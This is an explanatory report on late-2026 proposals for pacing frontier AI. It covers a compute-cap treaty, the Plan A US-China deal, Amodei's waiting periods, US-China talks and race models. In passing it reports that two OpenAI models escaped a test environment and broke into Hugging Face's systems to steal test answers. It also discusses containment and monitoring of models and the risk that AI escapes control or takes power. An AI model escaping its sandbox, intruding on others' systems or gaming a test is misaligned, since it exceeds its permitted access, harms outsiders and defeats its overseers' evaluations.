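One objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under their draft, a technical body would test the models that countries train within the cap and could propose a different cap. Their reasoning is a good argument for limiting compute but a weaker one for the specific figure of 10^24, and they describe their figures as guesses. Finke thinks limits based on capabilities may eventually work without relaxation conditions, but nobody yet has a measure of capabilities that developers could not game.

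Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until the danger is clearer, because by then someone may have trained a dangerous model. Inspectors would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much more intrusive. Their draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Models have become far stronger since then, and a cap on new training would leave existing models running, so a treaty signed now might need some controls on use.

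Others prefer a short pause in which AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable and trustworthy enough, and they point out that leaders could still end a long halt early. Under the draft's rules, however, either the United States or China could block an early end.

The opposite complaint is that the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips in place. A country that broke the treaty could start a banned training run at once. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on other members to detect a violation and stop it in time.

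Chip registers, inspectors and files on researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give control of it to ten people or fewer. This answer is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. People who doubt that will see the surveillance as a definite drawback, accepted to prevent an unlikely harm.

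Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe there is even a 10 percent chance of extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at least that high. But leaders would also have to believe that the country that built superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else. Neither side would then have a reason to cheat, and the cap would be nearly as easy to keep as the ban on chemical weapons. If leaders thought the winner could control superintelligence, the cap would be more like the limits on battleships, and each government would worry about finishing second.

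## AI limits that would rise over time

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China. The deal would restrict AI development tightly at first and then let it advance in agreed steps, whereas the MIRI draft has a fixed cap.

### A ceiling that two countries raise together

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American government makes good decisions throughout, while other governments pursue their own interests. Companies build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030, when they would have built it without the deal. The outline below follows Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario.

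| Period | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability |
| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops rising near the level of top human experts |
| Around 2040 | Governments give AI systems they trust the final say over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

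The deal starts with chips because inspectors can find them. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so both governments could station inspectors there and send every new chip to a licensed data centre. The plan estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly from sales records and large data centres' electricity use. Those chips would also move to licensed sites, where each country could inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

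If a country had a million chips, the missing 1.5 percent would be 15,000. That many H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's cap in less than a day. Plan A accepts the gap because it calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

Once inspections work, both countries raise the ceiling together and at the same rate. American and Chinese companies keep competing below it, and people everywhere can use their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this disclosure applies to the data centres that train models, while those that serve customers stay private.

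The ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s because the plan's safety measures would not work beyond that level. Until then, governments would rely mainly on containment. The models would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and other AI systems would monitor everything they do. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence. Researchers would use the contained models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

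That stop would probably strain the deal more than anything before it. By then, in the scenario, AI is making economies grow by double-digit or even triple-digit percentages a year, and each government could expect even faster growth from the next generation of models. Plan A would therefore be tested late, much as an emissions schedule is tested by the deep cuts at its end, even though Plan A's formal limit would have been loosening for years.

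Growth could also upset the balance between the two countries. If two economies of equal size grew by 150 and 100 percent a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. The plan would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

Under Plan A, other countries would join later as observers with little voting power. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of future wealth from AI. Alexander calls this a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since he thinks no other country can do much with AI. Developing countries in the ozone treaty share control of its fund, but Plan A's observers would have to trust the United States and China to keep providing these benefits.

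### Why the authors fear a deal that lasts too long

The plan aims to finish within a decade or two, mainly because it assumes the deal will eventually break down. Alexander cites the nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow, which held for a few decades and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A hidden project also becomes more dangerous with time. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a system that needs a city-sized data centre today might one day need only a university's computers, which inspectors could not track. Alexander adds, though the main text does not, that a long delay prolongs other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help prevent.

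These reasons for hurrying conflict with the plan's condition for relaxing the limits. Governments are supposed to hand over control of nuclear weapons only when they are very sure the AI systems are safe, and nobody knows whether that will take until 2040 or 2070. Alexander argues that after the handover the world could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if necessary, because trustworthy AI would prevent the deal from collapsing. Being able to wait after the handover does not help if the research needed for the handover takes too long.

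Some readers of the AI Futures Project scenario wanted a slower plan. In an online discussion, one proposed restricting the supply of chips much more heavily, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Another objected that if researchers can share their ideas freely, someone will probably find a way to train dangerous AI on modest hardware. The project replied that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It also conceded that a longer halt might be better than Plan A.

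Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can show whether both countries are keeping a deal, but cannot settle which country should be ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Alexander himself argues that China would sign because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

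The authors know the politics are difficult. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

### The staff statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

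The statement came after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Even so, the signers did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause. A government could agree to the request without accepting any limit, which helps explain how staff at rival companies could all sign it.

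The Plan A team responded within days with limits that the United States could impose alone. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would cap the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors. The government could tighten that cap if China adopted similar rules and loosen it if China sped up.

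The team's example shows how little such limits might achieve without China. In the example, AI would have a 75 percent chance of irreversibly taking control if development ran at full speed. Limits that still kept the United States ahead of China would reduce that chance to about 40 percent.

### Amodei's three steps and four levels

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down because AI was speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and because a swarm of agents like OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

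His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they can check its safety practices. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The third step has four levels for dealing with China, which the policy writer Aditya Sinha described in a column for The New Indian Express. The first is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the top two are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a full pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, also proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to build the next.

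| Commitment | Who has to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators within a company | That company | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it |
| 14-day wait | That company | Anthropic is adopting it as an experiment |
| 60- to 90-day wait | US lawmakers | Proposed |
| Shared limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democracies, with government support | Proposed |
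| Ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | United States and China | Proposed |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | United States and China | Proposed |
| Full pause | United States and China | Amodei considers it unlikely |

The order resembles an emissions schedule without dates. One company can make the early commitments with little sacrifice, while the last requires two rival governments to give up something they both want. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order. But in remarks quoted by *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, he described the bioweapons ban as something Trump and Xi might agree on soon, and the speed limit as a longer-term goal that would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives.

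The bioweapons ban would have some value even if, as the post argues, nobody could detect a violation in time, because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons and each has its own reasons to restrict them. The post therefore overstates its case in calling even this ban worthless. But like other easy first steps, the ban would do little to show whether either government would accept a limit that required sacrifice.

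The speed limit is also hard to verify. Amodei models it on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles from 1972. Sinha points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the data centres could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them, which is a larger concession than a promise about biological weapons.

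Amodei also differs from the Plan A team in wanting to keep the American lead as large as possible, so that democracies have room to slow down, as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports. He asks Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sinha compares this with a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its cases, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not if its chip supply is cut. On this reasoning, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more than export controls, though the controls would still provide more time if Beijing was not persuaded.

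### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei suggests an initial legal wait of 60 to 90 days after a frontier model finishes training before the model can help improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule would apply only to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

A fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. A 90-day wait would lengthen a twelve-month cycle between model generations by at most a quarter, but it could double a three-month cycle. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, since people and older models would keep working. The Plan A team had made this argument in August for a similar rule, under which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to oppose such a rule, because they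 would expect it to change little.

Anthropic itself waits 14 days for each model that advances the frontier, and it is delaying the main training run of its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what each measure would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
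|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the two-or-three-day figure is slightly too low. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule would apply to every small improvement.

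The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Lifland regards the 14-day wait as useful practice for a longer one, but he wants the United States to pause AI research now and try to negotiate a deal with China. The United States would resume research only if China was determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without falling behind.

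Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that careful companies can make the risks very small. The disagreement over a pause is largely about how long safety research will take. If one or two years are enough, the United States might be able to slow down for that long without losing its lead. Lifland expects the research to take many years, which is longer than any American lead.

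The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. He supports most of the proposed rules but doubts they would be effective, because a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and conceals the problem. He adds that the evaluators have not received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

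### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments both responded coldly to Amodei's September essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. That is a fair description of the essay, though Amodei would reply that the lead makes slowing down possible.

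The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September.

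Before that round, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two sides to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it expected no treaty. The announced results were more modest, with Trump and Xi agreeing on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The channel could matter if AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without orders, because Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that it had not planned an attack.

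The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. "SI" ("super intelligence") is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

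Washington's position on limits is not entirely consistent. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Amodei notes that a White House accord has recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Bessent, who leads the talks with China, describes American companies' lead as a "shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

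Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. By early December, the two governments had announced no limits on how either country trains AI or how capable its models may become. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

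### Who gains from a slower race

Häggström and Lifland find Amodei's plan too weak, while others suspect it would protect the leading companies. If the law required a certificate for each new level of capability, the leaders would get theirs first, and later competitors would have to pay for the same tests with less money. Sinha reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI phoned Trump and stopped a plan for the industry to regulate itself, arguing that it would entrench the top three companies.

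The investor David Sacks argues that the leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission and that companies already have to pay for the harm their products cause. Sinha answers that the OpenAI agents attacked outsiders, who are not protected by the choices customers make, and that liability applies only after the damage is done. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and says that following the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. Sinha also doubts that Anthropic controls its regulators, since the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March.

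The criticism of the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who work for the government, but AI companies invite and contract their own evaluators. Sacks notes that METR, one of the evaluating organisations, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory, so a company could not shut out evaluators it disliked. The law would help more if the government also chose and paid the evaluators.

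Countries behind the leaders have a similar complaint. Sinha ranks India third in AI and points out that every measure in the essay for slowing China would also slow anyone else. Plan A would at least give these countries access to the strongest legal models, but the United States and China would decide how strong those models could be.

The waiting period is an exception, because it binds only companies at the frontier. A company a year behind could immediately use its newest model for research and narrow the gap. The rule is therefore hard to dismiss as protection for the leaders, but it also gives the US government a reason to refuse a long wait unless China accepts one too.

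## A climate-style schedule applied to AI, with numbers

Amodei's proposed waiting period would be easier on companies behind the frontier, much as the ozone treaty was easier on developing countries. The schedule below applies the same idea to countries and adds later cuts, using the two compute thresholds in the MIRI draft. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

| Period | Cap for leading countries | Cap for other countries |
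|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Years 11–20 | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| From year 21 | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |

This schedule would fail for AI because training becomes more efficient every year and the followers are only months behind the leaders, even though its terms resemble those of the ozone schedule.

### A 99 percent cut that loosens the limit

A compute cap limits the compute used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given point on that scale falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

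Suppose governments fix a cap at 10^24 FLOP and training becomes six times more efficient each year. After three years, efficiency would have risen 216-fold, so a model trained within the cap could match one that takes 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP today. To keep the limit on capability constant, governments would have to divide the cap by six each year. The cap would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 2.6 years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years, in today's FLOP | Cap after three years that holds the real limit steady | Time until that cap reaches 10^22 FLOP |
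|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |

Dividing the limit by six each year means cutting it by 83 percent annually just to offset progress. Climate negotiators would face the same problem if every tonne of coal released six times as much carbon dioxide as it did the year before. By contrast, the Kigali Amendment gives China until 2045 to cut its HFC use by 80 percent.

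In the illustrative schedule, the leaders' cap falls by 99 percent after ten years. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, a given amount of compute would by then do the work of 1,024 times as much today, so the new cap would allow models that now take about 10^25 FLOP. That is about ten times the original cap, so the limit would be looser despite the cut.

The rate of progress is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues based their estimate on three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave results ranging from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold gain. For lack of data, they also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier range of twofold to sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold a year and warns that AI systems that do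 AI research could speed up progress.

The twofold rate may be more accurate under a treaty. The MIRI draft would restrict research on better training methods, and a cap would also keep researchers from testing their ideas on the largest models. But research is harder for governments to detect than data centres are. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their cap to be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect, "potentially much more".

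A fixed cap would still slow AI down. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models have improved each year by roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and better algorithms alone would account for a little over half of that. A cap set well below current practice would also make new models less capable than existing ones at first. The research group Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. A company could train an equally capable model within the 10^24 FLOP cap by about the end of 2027 at the sixfold rate, but not until 2031 at the twofold rate.

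Governments would also have to count the compute used for training after the initial stage. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that this later training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. On that estimate, a cap on initial training alone would by then miss more than half of the companies' compute.

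A falling cap eventually becomes very hard to enforce. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves outside monitored sites, would reach a cap of 10^22 FLOP in a week. A year later, at the sixfold rate, they would reach the cap in about a day. Inspectors would have to track much smaller clusters while hardware kept getting cheaper. Plan A's ceiling on capability avoids this problem, but it requires a measure of capability that both governments trust.

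### A ten-year exemption and a gap of months

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a British government estimate that the leading Chinese models with downloadable weights are four to seven months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days in December.

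A ten-year exemption is about 17 times the average gap between American and Chinese companies. If American companies stopped advancing on the first day and Chinese companies continued at their usual pace, the Chinese companies would reach the frontier in about seven months, with more than nine years of exemption left. To keep an exempt country behind the leaders, negotiators would have to make the exemption shorter than the gap, which would leave the country little time to build anything.

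China would probably not get such an exemption, since both the MIRI draft and Plan A treat it as a leader. Other countries are further behind, but Scher and colleagues expect the next closest to need only a couple of years to catch up, a fifth of the exemption's length.

A company from a capped country could avoid the cap by building a data centre in an exempt country and training its next model there, even if the exempt country had no AI companies of its own. Shipowners do something similar when they register their ships in Liberia or Panama. Finke puts the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months. A treaty could apply the cap to a company wherever it trains, but the company's researchers could still leave and found a new one abroad.

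These estimates measure how quickly a follower catches up while the leader keeps advancing, and following is easier than leading. Chinese companies may have gained a lot from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output), though several dispute this. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that American measures against distillation and chip rentals could widen the gap to nine months. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, an exempt follower would have no stronger model to copy once it caught up, and might slow down.

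Better algorithms would still help a small exempt country. At the sixfold rate, a model equal to GPT-5 would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by August 2028, or roughly seven months on sixteen H100s. At the twofold rate, the same cluster would need more than 16 years. The danger of exempting a small country therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows well.

American officials might reject even a short exemption. On a visit to Washington, Qian spoke to people who wanted a larger lead over China before slowing down. When Qian asked how large the lead had to be, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of particular Chinese advantages, such as abundant electricity, influences policy more than measured gaps do, although China's electricity cannot make up for the chips it lacks.

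### Harm that accumulates and harm from a single project

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so a country that joins a climate agreement late causes only part of the total harm. Suppose a country produces 2 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and would have halved them without a ten-year exemption. The delay adds about 5.8 billion tonnes, roughly what the world emits in five weeks. These emissions do real harm, but other countries' cuts still reduce warming, and those countries could cut more to make up the difference.

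AI development may work differently. If a model beyond some level of capability could escape human control and take power permanently, a single project could do all the harm, however careful the others were. Economists call protection against such harm a weakest-link good, because the least careful participant determines how much protection everyone gets.

The value of a treaty that exempts one member depends on how likely each project is to cause a catastrophe. If ten projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing one, the combined chance would be 65 percent. Stopping nine of them would reduce it to 10 percent, so the treaty would be far better than none. Assuming independence favors the treaty, though. If the projects all used similar methods that nobody fully understood, one flaw could affect them all. The exempt project could also continue until it built something more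 dangerous than any of the ten.

Many other harms from AI grow with use. Scher and colleagues list mass unemployment, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and police-state surveillance among the dangers that humanity could probably survive. Job losses and surveillance, at least, resemble emissions, because a country that regulates late adds its own share of the harm and bears much of that share itself. A grace period for rules on hiring software or facial recognition would be no more dangerous than one in climate policy. Engineered pathogens don't fit this pattern well, since one release could kill people everywhere.

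A uniform cap already gives a grace period to countries that are well below it. A country whose largest model took 10^21 FLOP could train one with a thousand times as much compute before reaching a cap of 10^24. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace the country would take more than four years to reach the cap. The original ozone rule similarly let developing countries increase their use of CFCs up to a fixed level while their required cuts were delayed.

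But the ozone treaty set that level per person. An equal allowance of compute per person would let India train models about four times as large as America's, though the danger of a model does not depend on the population of the country that built it. Per-person formulas such as contraction and convergence therefore do not suit a limit of this kind.

### When a leader's pause invites a sprint

Governments' incentives matter as much as the size of the gap. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two countries that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. They found four possible situations, depending on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be for both, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

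| Situation | Leader | Follower | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both see a loss of control as extremely costly |
| Trust | Pauses if the follower does | Pauses if the leader does | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The follower sees a chance to overtake and fears a loss of control less |
| Preemption | Races | Races | The two are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe |

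In a simplified example, the leader has paused and the follower must choose whether to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. Pausing gives the follower a 10 percent chance of winning, so it is worth 0.1. Racing raises that chance to 40 percent but brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, the figure that Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of experts. Racing is therefore worth 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34, minus 15 percent of the harm from a catastrophe. The follower races unless it thinks that harm would be more than 1.6 times the value of winning.

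If the loser instead gets 0.3, because the winner shares some of the benefits, pausing is worth 0.37 and racing 0.49 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. The follower now pauses if it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 0.8 times the prize. Sharing the benefits of AI can thus make the follower willing to pause even if it fears catastrophe less. Statements such as Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" have the opposite effect, as a column in The New Indian Express points out, because they suggest that the loser gets nothing.

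An exemption would make the follower's sprint legal. It would also remove the trade penalties or loss of reputation that might have discouraged the sprint. The model doesn't include these deterrents.

A greater fear of catastrophe can give a country more reason to race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each country trusts its own safety measures more than its rival's. This raises the value of going first by D × (π_self − π_rival), where D is the damage from a catastrophe and π_self and π_rival are the country's estimates of the chance that its own AI and its rival's will turn out safe. If a government puts those chances at 80 and 60 percent, and thinks a catastrophe would do ten times as much damage as the prize is worth, the added incentive to race is worth twice the prize.

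The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how a rival responds when a country holds back. Roussel and colleagues allow for the rival pausing too, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that it will go ahead and build the AI. A cap on both countries could lead the rival to pause, but exempting the rival would make it more likely to go ahead and give the leading country good reason not to sign.

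Laboratory games also suggest that followers are the most likely to neglect safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people acted as rival companies that could develop a technology safely or unsafely. The game lasted ten rounds on average, and the player who had taken the most steps won. Players who fell behind became more likely to choose unsafe development.

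*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a related game in which companies are tempted to play unsafe. A safe round moves a company forward one step and an unsafe round one and a half, so a follower three steps behind a safe leader draws level after six unsafe rounds. The follower also earns 2.4 points in each of those rounds, compared with 1 if both companies play safe. But only the company that takes a risk can suffer the setback, so the game is a poor guide to dangers that threaten everyone.

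### What developing countries and China ask for

Most calls for differentiated commitments on AI concern help and access, not permission to build more dangerous models. In July 2026, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries asked governments to apply common but differentiated responsibilities to AI (Lean 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). They wanted support for locally led AI and a public computing facility for researchers in poorer countries. They also called for a worldwide moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as autonomous weapons.

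Other proposals borrow directly from climate policy. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests an AI centre, modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre, to share technology and give technical help. In *Regulating AI Across Borders*, Ullah and Sohail (2025) propose a binding treaty with tiers of obligations and separate annexes for different sectors, which is closer to the climate convention's lists.

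China has also made access a central theme. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how China promoted a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, while the United States promoted one on safe and trustworthy AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a project co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, proposes sharing responsibilities unequally, as climate and trade rules do. It also criticises export controls and "technological blockades". China has its own interest in this criticism, because American export controls restrict its companies' access to chips.

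Developing countries want more than a place in the talks. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) criticises the present system for marginalising many of their priorities. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan, two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that a government is truly included only when it can test models, regulate what it buys, build its own datasets and get computing power. None of these requires a looser cap on training.

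### What could differ between countries

Governments could therefore keep one cap for everyone and vary the other terms.

| Term | Easier terms for poorer countries | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Cheap use of the strongest legal models | Misuse grows with use |
| Chips | More chips, kept at inspected sites | A country keeps them when it leaves |
| Money | Payment for inspections and data centres | Donors stop paying |
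| Inspection dates | More time for countries without large clusters | Foreign companies move chips there |
| Votes | A share of control over benefits | Disputes delay urgent decisions |

Access to foreign models is the most natural substitute for an exemption, because it gives a country much of what it would want from its own model. Providers can serve models from monitored data centres and cut off a user who tries to build a weapon, but they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. However, a country that depends on foreign models risks losing access in an unrelated dispute, so a promise of access is worth less than a data centre on its own territory.

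Funding is harder to arrange than it was under the ozone treaty, because nobody can calculate what a country loses by giving up a chance to build frontier AI, particularly if that chance was small. That treaty's Multilateral Fund could calculate what a factory spent on new equipment. Donors to an AI agreement could more easily pay for specific things, such as inspectors' salaries or computing time for hospitals and universities.

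A country can safely start inspections later only if it has few AI chips. A thousand H100s could exceed the 10^24 cap in 12 days, so even a month's delay would be too long for a country that had them. Other members would have to limit chip exports to a country until its inspections began, so a later inspection date would also mean later chip deliveries.

The most difficult choice is which decisions to put to a vote. Developing countries can block a tighter schedule under the ozone treaty, but an AI cap has to fall by 50 to 83 percent a year, which is too fast for members to hold such a vote before each cut. Members could instead agree in advance on an automatic yearly cut, based on measured gains in efficiency, and give developing countries an equal vote on money and access so that the leading countries could not withdraw those benefits on their own.
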